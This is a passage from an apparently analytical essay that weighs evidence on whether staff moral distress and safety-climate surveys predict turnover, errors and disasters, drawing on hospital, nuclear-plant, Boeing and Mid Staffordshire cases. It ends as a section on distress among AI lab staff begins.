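Only the system-level gap was statistically significant at the 0.05 level. If nurses want to leave because of distress about system-level problems such as understaffing, their intention to leave is evidence of how managers run the hospital. This explanation is plausible because a nurse can escape chronic understaffing by moving to a better-run hospital, but wherever she works in intensive care, some families will insist on treatment she thinks is futile.

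A sample of 79 nurses is too small to provide strong evidence. The published averages and spreads suggest that the true system-level gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 21 points. Testing three groups of items also raises the risk of a false positive. If the tests were independent and no real differences existed, there would still be a 14% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

Having one p-value below 0.05 and the other above it also doesn't show that system-level distress matters more than patient-level distress. Nurses who intended to leave scored about 0.54 standard deviations higher on the system items and 0.33 higher on the patient items, but in a sample this small, chance could easily produce the difference between those two figures. Petrișor and colleagues also calculated how often a randomly chosen nurse who intended to leave would outscore one who did not. The result was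 65% for both the system items and the total score, so by this test the system items did no better than the whole questionnaire.

An American study gives the Romanian result some support. Sheppard, Runk and colleagues, in *Nursing Moral Distress and Intent to Leave Employment During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, emailed the MMD-HP to all 359 nurses at a Virginia hospital in the summer of 2020, and 129 completed it. The researchers analysed the 107 who spent most of their time on direct care, 41 of whom were thinking of leaving. These 41 averaged 171 points, compared with 100 for the others, but the gap varied enormously from item to item:

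| Item (maximum 16) | Thinking of leaving | Not thinking of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to cut costs prevents the best care | 12.9 | 6.1 |
| Administrators do not act on a problem that harms care | 11.6 | 4.9 |
| Fear of retribution for speaking up | 10.5 | 4.1 |
| Too little support to report a violation | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Family insists on aggressive treatment | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Aggressive treatment of a patient who will probably die anyway | 5.2 | 5.6 |

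Sheppard and colleagues asked nurses specifically about leaving because of moral distress, which probably exaggerates the gap in total scores between those thinking of leaving and the rest. But if the wording alone were responsible, every item should show a gap, and the two end-of-life items show almost none. The items on reporting, which are relevant to safety, also clearly separated the two groups, although they contributed very little to the total in the German data.

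Among the dialysis nurses, distress over futile care had the weakest correlation with turnover intention of the five groups of causes (0.27), which agrees with the Virginia results. But distress over doctors' practice had the strongest (0.53), ahead of institutional factors (0.42). So distress over futile care seems to have relatively little to do with wanting to leave, but nobody has yet shown that problems with the system matter more than problems with colleagues.

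### Which comes first?

All the studies above are cross-sectional, meaning each person answered at a single point in time. This is normal for the field. *Correlates of turnover intention among nursing staff in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Tolksdorf, Tischler and Heinrichs, 2022) reviewed 19 studies, 18 of which were cross-sectional surveys.

A link between distress and intention to leave has at least three possible explanations. Unsafe staffing might distress a nurse enough that she looks for another job. Or she might decide to leave for better pay and then judge her ward more harshly because she no longer has a reason to defend it. Or months of night shifts might wear her out, making her both view the ward bleakly and want to leave. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations if they measure distress and intention to leave only once, on the same day.

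Moral distress can be an early warning even if it does not cause staff to leave. If unsafe staffing causes both distress and departures, distress is still a sign of unsafe staffing. Distress would be a less reliable warning if the scores reflected general unhappiness with the job, because a dispute about pay could then raise them on a ward where patients were safe.

In *The relationship between moral distress, burnout, and considering leaving a hospital job*, Maunder et al. (2023) measured moral distress among staff at a Toronto hospital with the MMD-HP in spring 2021, then asked the same staff about leaving about nine months later. Among patient-facing staff, 5% of those with minimal distress were considering leaving their job or healthcare altogether, compared with 35% of those with medium distress and 38% of those with high distress. The difference between minimal and high distress remained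 after the researchers took burnout into account.

These results are weaker than they look. "Minimal" meant a score of 5 or less out of 432, and only 22 patient-facing staff scored that low, so the 5% is probably one person. The results for medium and high distress hardly differed. The researchers asked about leaving only in the last survey, so they couldn't distinguish staff who already wanted to leave in spring 2021 from staff whose distress later made them want to.

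Maunder and his co-authors also found evidence that burnout and moral distress worsen each other. Loss of empathy for patients is one symptom of burnout, and staff who had lost more of it in autumn 2020 reported more moral distress the following spring. Those with more moral distress in spring were more burnt out the next winter. But the researchers measured moral distress only once, so it may have been high all along.

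Burnout could therefore explain much of the link between moral distress and leaving. *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others), reports that burnout correlates at 0.48 with turnover intention and at 0.32 with moral distress. If burnout were the only thing connecting moral distress to turnover intention, those two should correlate at about 0.15 (0.48 × 0.32). The Saudi studies found 0.33, which suggests that burnout is not the whole explanation. This check is rough because the figures come from different groups of nurses. Tutty and colleagues found a much stronger correlation of 0.55 between moral distress and emotional exhaustion. Using that figure raises the expected correlation to 0.26, which would leave much less of the link unexplained by burnout.

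### From intention to departure

Many people who think about leaving stay. At the Virginia hospital, 41 of the 107 nurses analysed (38%) were thinking of leaving, but only 8% of the hospital's nurses had left in 2020. At that rate, about nine of the 107 would leave in a year. Even if all nine were among the 41, nearly four in five of the 41 would stay. If turnover rose to 13%, as the hospital expected for 2021, about two-thirds would stay.

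People's accounts of their own past give a similar impression. Among the Swedish dietitians, 58 had considered leaving a job over moral distress and stayed, while 28 had left one. Among the 45 cancer surgeons in *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Moral Distress Among Surgeons*, eight had considered leaving a previous post for this reason and three had left one. Both surveys probably underestimate departures, because they reached only people still working in the profession.

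Turnover intention is a poor forecast of whether a particular person will leave. Someone with a mortgage and no other hospital within driving distance may want to leave for years without doing so, while someone who is happy at work may move away for a partner's job. As a warning, though, intention has an advantage over a resignation because the person is still there and a manager can ask what is wrong.

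### The survivor effect

If the most distressed staff leave first, average distress in the next survey falls even though nothing has improved, a distortion known as the survivor effect.

Suppose ten nurses on a ward score 9, 8, 8, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 on the Moral Distress Thermometer. The ward is dangerously short of staff, and the three nurses with the highest scores resign.

| What happens | Staff | Average score |
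|---|---|---|
| Before anyone leaves | 10 | 4.5 |
| The three most distressed nurses leave | 7 | 2.9 |
| Three newcomers replace them, each scoring 1 | 10 | 2.3 |
| The staff shortage then gets worse, and the seven original nurses each go up a point | 10 | 3.0 |

A manager comparing the first and last surveys would see distress fall by a third, from 4.5 to 3.0, even though the ward had become more dangerous. Surveys of a small safety team at an AI lab would show the same false improvement if its most worried researchers resigned.

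In a large organisation the survivor effect is usually much smaller, because many of those who leave are not distressed. The American physician survey gives a rough idea of its size. Of the physicians who answered the question about leaving, 38.9% had high moral distress. If everyone who intended to leave had gone, the share among the rest would have been 33.8%. If only a fifth of them had gone, it would have been 38.1%, a change too small to notice. The effect is most dangerous in small teams and where distress is the main reason people leave.

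Staff departures may also have affected the research on moral distress. In the physician survey, the odds of high moral distress were 43% lower for doctors aged 65 and over than for those under 35. Perhaps doctors grow calmer with age or move into less troubling work, or perhaps the most distressed had already left medicine. The same problem affects tests of the crescendo model, which predicts that distress builds up over a career. If the people whose distress builds up fastest leave early, a survey could find no link between experience and distress even if the model is right.

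The best protection is to compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones. On the invented ward, the seven nurses who stayed averaged 2.9 in the first survey and 3.9 in the last, which correctly shows that things got worse. The hospital should also keep the last scores of the three who left, since an early warning is meant to catch scores like an 8 or a 9 shortly before a resignation.

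## Is moral distress linked to errors in hospitals?

Papers on moral distress often state as fact that it harms patients. For example, *Study of the Psychometric Properties of the Spanish Version* (Girela-López, Beltran-Aroca and colleagues, 2022) states in its introduction that moral distress correlates with lower quality of care and patient safety, though the study collected no data on either.

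There is little evidence that moral distress is linked to errors in hospitals. Only one study appears to have compared moral distress with counts of actual errors and harm, and it found no general link. The other studies rely on nurses' opinions of their own work. Much more research has examined burnout and errors. It finds a strong link when doctors report their own mistakes, but a weak link or none when someone else counts them.

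### Moral distress and the quality of care

*Moral distress in intensive care unit personnel* (Dodek, Norena and colleagues, 2019) tested whether moral distress among staff in 13 intensive care units was associated with medication errors or five kinds of adverse event (harm to patients from their care) over two years. It generally found no association with either, according to AONL's summary for nurse managers, *ICU staff moral distress may not be linked to adverse events*. The exception was that nurses with more moral distress intercepted more near misses (mistakes caught before they reach the patient) for each error in giving a drug.

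Thirteen units are too few to rule out a link. If the researchers compared whole units, a correlation would have to be at least about 0.55 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Only about one such study in six would detect a true correlation of 0.3.

The cause of the distress may matter too. Advancing Health's *Improving Care*, from a research centre in British Columbia, describes a survey by Dodek's group of more than 650 staff in 13 of the province's intensive care units, apparently the same ones. Cost control and end-of-life care were associated with high distress. A nurse distressed because a family insists on futile treatment is not obviously more likely to give someone the wrong dose. If such cases made up much of the distress score, they could hide a link between medication errors and distress over staffing. Dodek has told Advancing Health that moral distress can have "serious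 effects" on the safety and quality of care, but his study of errors gives that claim little support.

The near-miss result is harder to interpret. Distressed nurses may check more carefully, or they may be readier to report what they catch. Or doctors and pharmacists on their units may make more mistakes, in which case distress would be a sign of a dangerous unit where nurses were preventing the harm. The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested several outcomes.

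In *The relationship between moral distress and clinical care quality among nurses*, Safari, MohammadPour and colleagues (2024) asked 252 nurses at an Iranian hospital to rate their moral distress and the quality of care. The total distress score had almost no correlation with quality (0.03). Safari and colleagues nevertheless conclude that more distressed nurses give better care, because ratings of the frequency and intensity of distress were associated with quality when analysed separately.

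That conclusion depends on very few people. Only five nurses rated care as "undesirable", and four of them were in the group with the least frequent distress. The share who rated care as "desirable" did not rise steadily with the frequency of distress. It was 86% in the low and moderate groups, 95% in the high group and 75% in the very high group. The researchers had chosen their sample size using an earlier study that found a correlation of −0.18, meaning that more distressed nurses reported slightly worse care. Even a correlation of that size would mean that distress accounts for only about 3% of the variation in reported care.

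A Turkish study, *Missed nursing care and its causes and effects on moral distress* (Bakırlıoğlu, Çetinkaya and Teki, 2025), surveyed 153 neonatal intensive care nurses, recruited online, about care that nurses delay or leave out, known as missed care. The nurses' ratings of the reasons for missed care explained about 18% of the variation in their moral distress, and the reasons that mattered were poor communication and too few staff. But the researchers did not test whether distressed nurses missed more care. Some nurses may also have read the scale for how much care they missed backwards, since about 37% said they always failed to respond to calls or alarms within five minutes, while 25% said they never failed.

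These weaknesses are common in the field. *Registered Nurses' and nursing students' perspectives on moral distress and its effects* (Watts, Sydor and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 articles, most of which were correlational and used convenience samples, made up of whoever was easiest to recruit.

### Burnout and self-reported errors

Burnout overlaps with moral distress, so studies of burnout and errors are indirect evidence of whether moral distress is linked to errors. In the best-known survey, Tawfik and colleagues (2018) asked American physicians whether they had made a major medical error in the past three months. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error*, a review, gives the results for 6,586 of them. Of those who reported an error, 77.6% were burnt out, compared with 51.5% of the rest. The odds ratio from these percentages is about 3.3, or 2.2 after the researchers adjusted for other differences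 between the physicians.

The same review cites a meta-analysis of 13 studies and 20,643 physicians, in which burnt-out physicians had 2.72 times the odds of reporting an error. *The relationship between resident burnout and safety-related and acceptability-related quality of healthcare* covers eight studies of residents (doctors in specialist training) and also finds a consistent link.

### Burnout and recorded errors

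The link between burnout and patient safety is much weaker when researchers use records or observers instead of physicians' own reports. In their 2018 meta-analysis, Panagioti and colleagues warned that burnout may endanger patients, but found no significant link with safety outcomes recorded in healthcare systems. Mangory, Ali and colleagues (2021) point out this gap in *Effect of burnout among physicians on observed adverse patient outcomes*, which reviews 11 studies whose outcomes did not depend on physicians' own reports. Four found a clear link with burnout, six found none and one had mixed results.

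The type of outcome seems to matter. The table shows the five studies most relevant to safety.

| What the researchers counted | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in ordering medication | Paediatric residents at three US hospitals | Similar error rates with and without burnout |
| Medication prescription errors | 54 first-year US residents | Fewer errors among burnt-out residents |
| Medical errors and adverse events | 31 French intensive care units | No link with burnout |
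| Deaths, compared with the number expected | Intensive care units in 48 Swiss hospitals | More deaths where staff were more emotionally exhausted |
| Hospital admissions that a family doctor might have prevented | Danish family doctors | More admissions among patients of burnt-out doctors |

The first three studies counted errors, and none found more among burnt-out staff. The other two clear links were with how often doctors referred patients elsewhere and how often patients changed doctors.

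Newer reviews still disagree about whether burnout is linked to safety events. *Healthcare workers' sustainable employability in relation to quality of care* (van de Voort, Leistikow and Weenink, 2025) compared existing reviews. Four linked burnout with more events, but two others found this only for errors that staff perceived, not for errors found in patients' charts.

### Why do the two kinds of evidence differ?

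Burnt-out doctors may judge themselves more harshly. An exhausted doctor might call a small mistake a major error when a colleague who made the same mistake would soon forget it. This would produce a link between burnout and reported errors in surveys even if both made equally many mistakes.

Hospital records may instead miss errors. The nursing researcher Bernadette Melnyk told Relias, a healthcare training company, that self-reports may be more accurate than hospital data because staff are sometimes fearful. *Moral distress, compassion fatigue, and perceptions about medication errors* (Maiden, Georges and Connelly, 2011) found that intensive care nurses with more burnout were more negative about the usefulness of reporting errors. If they also reported fewer errors, the records would be least complete on the wards with the most burnout.

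However, missing reports cannot explain the result for the paediatric residents, because trained observers collected and rated the errors. The same study found that depressed residents made 6.2 times as many errors as the others. The French study also linked depression, but not burnout, to errors. So both studies counted errors well enough to detect a link with depression.

All three studies that counted errors may still have missed a weaker link with burnout, because they divided staff into those who were burnt out and those who were not, which discards information. Mangory and colleagues note that studies with finer measures of burnout tended to find links with worse care. Burnout probably has some connection with worse care, but the odds ratios from self-reports are likely to exaggerate its connection with errors.

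Moral distress should be linked to errors even more weakly than burnout is. The odds ratio of 2.72 for burnout and self-reported errors is roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.27. *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses* reports a correlation of 0.32 between moral distress and burnout, based on only two studies. If burnout were the only link between moral distress and self-reported errors, the two should correlate at about 0.09 (0.27 × 0.32). A study would need roughly 1,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that weak, and the Iranian and Turkish studies were both far smaller.

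### Why might distress and errors go together?

If a larger study did find more errors on wards with more moral distress, there would be three possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

Distress might cause errors. A nurse who is still upset about her last patient may misread the next one's chart, and one who has learned that nobody listens may stop pointing out doses that look wrong. Dodek and colleagues suggest that moral distress may be associated with both distraction and "hyper-vigilance", whose effects could cancel each other out in the error counts. There is some evidence that burnout precedes errors. West and colleagues surveyed American medical residents repeatedly and found that those who were burnt out were more likely to report an error later. Nobody appears to have run a similar study of moral distress.

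Errors might also cause distress. One nurse interviewed for *Explaining the consequences of missed nursing care from the perspective of nurses* said that a nurse who fails to make the required half-hourly checks of a patient's vital signs during a blood transfusion will suffer moral distress "because of this negligence". Similarly, West and colleagues found that residents who reported an error became more burnt out afterwards.

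Many surveys cannot rule out the reverse effect, that errors cause distress. In *Critical Care Nurses' Mental, Physical Health Connected to Preventable Medical Errors*, Davis describes a survey in which 67% of nurses with higher stress scores reported making medical errors, compared with 56.5% of those with little or no stress. But the survey covered errors over the past five years, so many of them probably happened before the stress it measured.

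The remaining explanation is that bad conditions cause both moral distress and errors. Kusterbeck and Evans, in *Staffing Shortages Create Moral Dilemmas, Injuries*, describe a nurse whose patient was confused and agitated. The nurse knew that the patient needed a sitter, someone to stay at the bedside and keep the patient oriented and safe. The hospital was too short of staff to provide one, so the nurse gave anti-anxiety medication instead. The shortage distressed the nurse, and the shortage rather than the distress exposed the patient to the risks of a drug that a sitter might have made unnecessary.

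Several surveys fit this explanation:

- In *Institutional Constraints as an Obstacle for Prioritizing Nursing Interventions*, 86% of Swedish critical care nurses said they had set different priorities during the pandemic, and nursing care gave way to medical treatment.
- AACN's *Improving work environment could reduce moral distress* (2018) reports that critical care nurses in healthier work environments have less moral distress.
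- In a study of nearly 8,000 surgeons, described in *Veterinarian burnout demographics and organizational impacts*, those who reported a recent major error worked 63.5 hours a week, compared with 58.9 for the others.

The Turkish results are less clear. Nurses who thought their unit had too few nurses averaged 78 points for moral distress, compared with 67 for those who thought it had enough, but chance could easily explain the gap.

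Moral distress questionnaires also include items about dangerous conditions. Having more patients than one can safely care for was among the three highest-scoring items in Alharbi and Hakamy's Saudi survey. In the Italian study *Moral Distress in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit*, unsafe staffing was the most frequent situation listed, but staff were most intensely distressed about keeping hopelessly ill children on ventilators. This difference is another reason to look at the items separately.

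### Does a warning sign have to cause the harm?

Moral distress can be an early warning of errors without causing them. As with resignations, it is enough that bad conditions cause both, that distress rises first, and that someone measures it in time. The usual claim that moral distress harms patients requires distress to cause errors.

Suppose a ward loses a third of its nurses in January. The remaining nurses report more distress in a February survey, and in April one of them, who has too many patients, gives a patient ten times the correct dose of a drug. The survey was a useful warning even if distress played no part in the overdose. Suppose instead that distress rose only in May, because the staff felt guilty about the overdose. The survey would have come too late for that patient, although it might still show that the ward had not fixed the problem.

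The cause also determines whether relieving distress would make patients safer. Counselling might reduce errors if distress makes nurses careless, but if a shortage of nurses causes both the distress and the errors, counselling might lower distress scores while leaving patients in just as much danger.

Dodek and colleagues found no general link between moral distress and errors, which is a problem for the early-warning argument as well as for the usual claim. If understaffing raises both distress and errors, units with more distress should tend to have more errors. The study may have missed this pattern because it had so few units, because distress over end-of-life care obscured it, or because nurses were catching the mistakes. These possibilities are reasons to run a better study, but they are not evidence that the pattern exists.

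A better study would follow many wards for at least a year, measure distress every few weeks and have trained observers count errors. Researchers could then check whether distress over particular problems, such as staffing or ignored reports, rose before errors did. They would also have to account for earlier errors, which might have caused the distress. Researchers in other hazardous industries have compared safety climate surveys with later accidents, but nobody appears to have run such a test with moral distress.

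## Have staff surveys given warning of accidents?

In several industries, workplaces with worse results on safety climate surveys tend to have slightly more injuries afterwards. The link is too weak to predict an accident at a particular workplace, but no one has evidence this good for moral distress as a warning sign. Boeing and an English hospital trust each had worrying staff survey results before the public learned of a disaster, though other organisations may have had similar results without a disaster.

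### Do bad answers come before injuries?

Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, wrote that researchers had struggled for 25 years to show a link between safety climate and safety performance. Part of the difficulty is that many studies compared survey ratings with injuries from before the survey, which may have lowered the ratings.

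In the meta-analysis *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) examined separately how well safety climate predicts injuries and how well injuries predict safety climate. A negative correlation means that a better climate goes with fewer injuries.

| Measured first | Measured later | Correlation | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group's safety climate | Injuries in the group | −0.24 | 11 |
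| Injuries in a group | The group's safety climate | −0.29 | 10 |
| Injuries to individuals | Each individual's view of the climate | −0.16 | 32 |

Injuries predicted safety climate slightly better than safety climate predicted injuries, but the difference could be due to chance. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke found the reverse, with a correlation of −0.33 when the survey came first and −0.22 when the injuries came first, though it mixed groups with individuals. Both meta-analyses support the claim that bad survey answers tend to come before injuries as well as after them, which is what early warning requires.

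A correlation of −0.24 means that climate accounts for about 6% of the variation in later injuries. Suppose a company ranks 200 work groups by safety climate and splits the list in half. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58 of the 100 groups in the worse half will have more injuries than the typical group, compared with 42 in the better half. The ranking would help the company decide which groups to inspect first, but it would be a poor basis for shutting down work.

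The link also varied widely between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation could lie anywhere from −0.65 to +0.18, so in some workplaces a survey may predict nothing. Surveys predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, so an old survey is a poor guide to current danger. The length of the counting period accounted for 39% of the variation between results.

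Some survey topics predicted injuries better than others. Staff's ratings of managers' commitment to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, and this was the only topic for which the likely range excluded zero. For safety procedures and safety communication, higher ratings went with more injuries (+0.19), although each figure rests on only four results. The questions about managers resemble the MMD-HP item on administrators who do not act on a problem that harms care. This is a modest reason to expect the system-level items to give better warning of accidents than the items about families and futile treatment.

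Injury counts, like hospital error records, can be incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that workers fail to report up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline. If workers underreport most where the climate is worst, the true link may be stronger than −0.24.

Studies that follow the same organisations over time have had mixed results. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes three. In a manufacturing company, groups with a worse safety climate had more minor injuries over the next five months. On 13 offshore oil and gas installations, the correlations were in the expected direction but were not statistically significant, and they were weaker in the second year. A five-year study found that a better climate led to safer behaviour, which in turn predicted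 fewer accidents the following year, but the climate scores themselves did not predict accidents.

### Nuclear plants

Morrow and colleagues ran their own study of almost the entire US nuclear power industry. Between June and August 2010, 2,876 workers at 63 sites answered a survey about safety culture, an average of 46 per site. They rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 to 7. The researchers then compared each site's average with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and in 2011. The table gives seven of these measures. With 63 sites, chance could easily produce any correlation between −0.25 and 0.25.

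| Performance measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety concerns reported to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings about how the site identifies and fixes problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| How closely the regulator was supervising the site | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
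| Harmful events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Accidents to staff | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The 2011 column is the fairer test because some of the 2010 events had already happened when staff answered the survey. The total score's correlation with the 11 performance measures averaged −0.26 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011, so it was about as closely related to the next year's performance as to the same year's. Morrow and colleagues describe the same-year links as generally stronger, which is true of most of their analyses that split the survey into nine topics, but not of the total score.

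However, the study does not show that the survey gave the regulator new information, because Morrow and colleagues did not adjust the 2011 results for performance in 2010. A site with a faulty pump might shut down repeatedly in both years, and its staff would know about the pump when they answered the survey. The regulator might have predicted the 2011 shutdowns just as well from the 2010 shutdowns alone.

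Results were more encouraging for two measures, concerns reported to the regulator and close supervision by the regulator. Both were weakly linked to the survey in 2010 and more strongly in 2011. Morrow and colleagues suggest that low scores may reflect problems that build up until the regulator has to respond. A leading indicator should show this pattern, but with only 63 sites, the change between years could also be due to chance.

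Workers at the same site often disagreed. The published statistics imply that only about 6% of the variation in individual scores came from differences between sites. An average of 46 people's scores is still fairly stable, but if only ten people per site had answered, nearly two-thirds of the variation in site averages would have been noise. This is a serious problem for comparing small teams.

People also seem to rate themselves more kindly than their workplace. Agreement with statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns" averaged 6.5 out of 7 and predicted very little. Ratings of whether colleagues questioned things and promptly reported problems predicted much more, correlating at −0.48 with the concerns that reached the regulator the following year.

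Nuclear accidents are too rare to study this way, so none of the 11 measures covered them. Morrow and colleagues had to assume that sites with more small failures are more likely to have a large one.

### Hospitals in England

The NHS, Britain's public health service, usually asks staff whether they would recommend their own hospital. *The friends and family test*, a study of their answers, notes that earlier research had linked staff morale with patient safety and clinical outcomes, but that it was hard to establish which caused which.

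Patients are asked a similar question, and in *How does staff and patient feedback on hospital quality relate to mortality*, Borrelli, Birch and Spencer (2023) compared their answers with those of staff at 128 hospital trusts (the organisations that run NHS hospitals) over three years. About 77% of staff would recommend their trust, compared with 96% of patients, and trusts recommended by more of their staff tended to be recommended by more of their patients. Because staff and patients answered separately, one person's bad mood could not have produced this link, as it could in most studies of moral distress. But patients can miss dangers that staff see, so agreement between the two groups is only limited evidence that a hospital is safe.

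### Boeing's survey on undue pressure

Some Boeing employees check the company's aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They owe the FAA an honest judgement, but Boeing pays their wages and sets their deadlines. Pressure to approve something they consider unsafe would be a textbook cause of moral-constraint distress.

Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, at the height of its work to certify the 737 MAX. More than 520 took part, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Of these, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and four-fifths of that group had experienced it more than once. In their comments, they mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and confusion about their dual role. In a letter to colleagues, the committee's DeFazio and Larsen added that 29% were concerned about the consequences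 of reporting such pressure. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that 97% understood the process for reporting it, so some employees knew how to report pressure but were concerned about what would happen if they did.

Boeing put the results in an internal presentation about "next steps" that same month. Congress learned of them about three years later from a whistleblower. Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* reports that Boeing had not included the survey in the documents it formally handed over.

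John Hamilton, then Boeing's chief engineer, told the committee that the company regularly trained managers in how to treat these employees and audited the results, and that the FAA had agreed with its actions. The committee thought the survey should have been a warning to both Boeing and the FAA. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure, but only in June 2019 and March 2020.

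By then two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The survey came 23 months before the first crash, which would have been ample time to act.

But it is much less clear what Boeing should have acted on. Flight-control software called MCAS played a key role in both crashes, and a general survey about pressure could not have identified it. The survey also covered staff working on a range of airliners. Boeing had much more specific evidence from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". At most, the survey could have shown that the people responsible for catching such a flaw felt under pressure.

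Another warning at Boeing shows how easily people can connect a concern to the wrong disaster in hindsight. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, warned of exhausted workers and schedule pressure and recommended that Boeing halt production. The first of the two 737 MAX crashes happened four months later. The House Transportation Committee criticised Boeing for continuing production, but found no evidence that the specific problems he identified there contributed to either crash. Boeing should have investigated Pierson's concerns, and he may well have been right about the factory, but the crashes do not prove it.

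### Mid Staffordshire

The Mid Staffordshire trust ran a hospital where emergency patients received dangerously poor care for years. The Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009) describes an emergency department with so few nurses that receptionists with no clinical training assessed arriving patients. On some wards, nurses failed to notice that patients were deteriorating, or noticed and did nothing. Between 2005 and 2008, the death rate among adults admitted as emergencies was 27% to 45% higher than expected. The Independent's *Mid Staffs inquiry* estimates 492 more deaths than expected over roughly the same period. That figure is a statistical comparison, so it does not show how many patients better care would have saved.

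The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry later collected the warning signs. The main ones involving staff appear below, with the official decisions that followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2002 | Inspectors report too few nurses, low morale, and a belief among staff that targets and finances come before the quality of care |
| August 2005 | The trust receives a report on whistleblowing complaints by two nurses |
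| March to September 2006 | The trust cuts its staff by 143 people to save money |
| May 2007 | The board discusses a survey in which some staff say they would not want to be treated at the hospital, or have a relative treated there |
| October 2007 | A nurse makes a whistleblowing complaint about the emergency department |
| February 2008 | The trust gains foundation status, which gives it more independence |
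| March 2008 | The Healthcare Commission, the national watchdog, opens its investigation |
| March 2009 | The Healthcare Commission publishes its findings |

The board saw the staff survey ten months before the investigation began and 22 months before the findings were published. The board expressed concern and asked the human resources department for an action plan. A nursing union's representative at the trust had reportedly disputed the results. The inquiry concluded that the reaction to these results, and to a poor patient survey at the same meeting, was "more administrative than one of concern" about standards of care.

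Giving the problem to human resources treated it as one of staff relations. National officials reacted in much the same way when a survey of the whole NHS found that many staff did not think patients were their trust's top priority. The acting head of NHS Employers said that this reflected communication with staff rather than "the actual reality of trusts' priorities", according to Public Finance's *Healthcare Commission survey uncovers NHS staff discontent*.

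Death rates among emergency patients had been higher than expected since 2003, so patients had been at risk for about four years by the time the board saw the results of the 2007 survey. The survey was therefore not strictly a leading indicator, and acting on it could have shortened the harm but not prevented it. The 2002 inspection was closer to an early warning, because staff were already describing an organisation that put money and targets first.

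### How many similar surveys came before nothing?

The meta-analysis and the nuclear study are better evidence than investigations of single disasters because they also included workplaces where nothing terrible happened. After a disaster, almost any bad survey looks like a warning. Investigators find that staff had been unhappy and conclude that someone should have listened, but they seldom visit organisations with equally unhappy staff and no disaster. Beus et al. (2019) note that others have attributed the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill to poor safety climates, but those attributions were also made after the events.

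Community Care reports that 128,000 NHS staff answered a question in the 2006 national survey about whether they would be happy with their own trust's care if they were patients. Only 39% said they would be, 27% said they would not, and the rest had no view. Many staff across the country therefore lacked confidence in their own trust's care, yet most trusts did not become national scandals. The inquiry's account of Mid Staffordshire's May 2007 board meeting does not give the percentage for that trust, so it does not show whether the trust's result was unusual.

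Patient surveys raise a similar problem. The board heard that the trust was in the worst 20% in the country, but a fifth of trusts always fall in that group. The trust's results in the Healthcare Commission's 2007 patient survey were more unusual, because it was in the worst 20% on 39 of 62 questions.

Death rates, a lagging indicator, singled out the trust much more clearly than the staff survey did. The trust's standardised rate for 2003–2006 was the fourth-highest in England. This clearer warning did not help, because managers explained it away as well, blaming the way the hospital recorded diagnoses.

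The nuclear study also shows that many low scores are not followed by a disaster. Six of the 63 sites must have scored in the bottom tenth, yet no American reactor melted down in 2010 or 2011. The low scores may still have reflected real weaknesses, but anyone who had used them to predict disasters would have been wrong about all six sites.

Boeing's result is the hardest to judge. The House committee called 39% "a remarkable figure", but that depends on how many similar employees report undue pressure at other manufacturers and in other years. If a third usually do, 39% is close to normal, although regulators might reasonably find the normal level alarming. If only 5% usually do, 39% would point to an emergency at Boeing. Companies have little reason to publish such surveys, and this one became public only because a whistleblower passed it on.

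Hindsight is not a complete excuse, however. Robert Francis, who chaired the Mid Staffordshire inquiry, acknowledged that he knew how badly things had turned out and that many others might have acted the same way. But he rejected hindsight as a defence in the case of a 2006 review of the trust's care for critically ill children. The reviewer had written to a senior official at the regional health authority because she was particularly worried about this trust, but the official did not read the review. Francis concluded that the review's concerns were serious even without other evidence to confirm them.

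Unlike the children's review and the simulator test, a staff survey rarely describes a particular danger that someone can check, so managers can use it mainly to decide where to start asking questions. The Mid Staffordshire board did not need to know whether its survey results were unusual before asking staff why they would not want their own relatives treated there.

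## What is known about distress among AI lab staff?

No published study appears to have used a validated moral distress scale at a frontier AI lab. Nobody knows what a typical lab employee would score on the Moral Distress Thermometer, whether evaluators would score higher than salespeople, or whether scores rise in the weeks before a release. The closest baseline is the scores that Tutty and colleagues collected from workers outside medicine, but those workers did many different jobs, so their scores are a poor guide to AI labs.

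The available evidence is indirect. Researchers have interviewed engineers and ethics staff, though none of these studies focused on frontier labs. Journalists have quoted unnamed lab employees, several researchers have publicly explained why they resigned, and a marketing agency has run a poll. The interviews are the strongest evidence because the researchers asked people directly about obstacles at work, and an obstacle is half of the definition of moral-constraint distress.

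### Interviews with engineers and ethics staff

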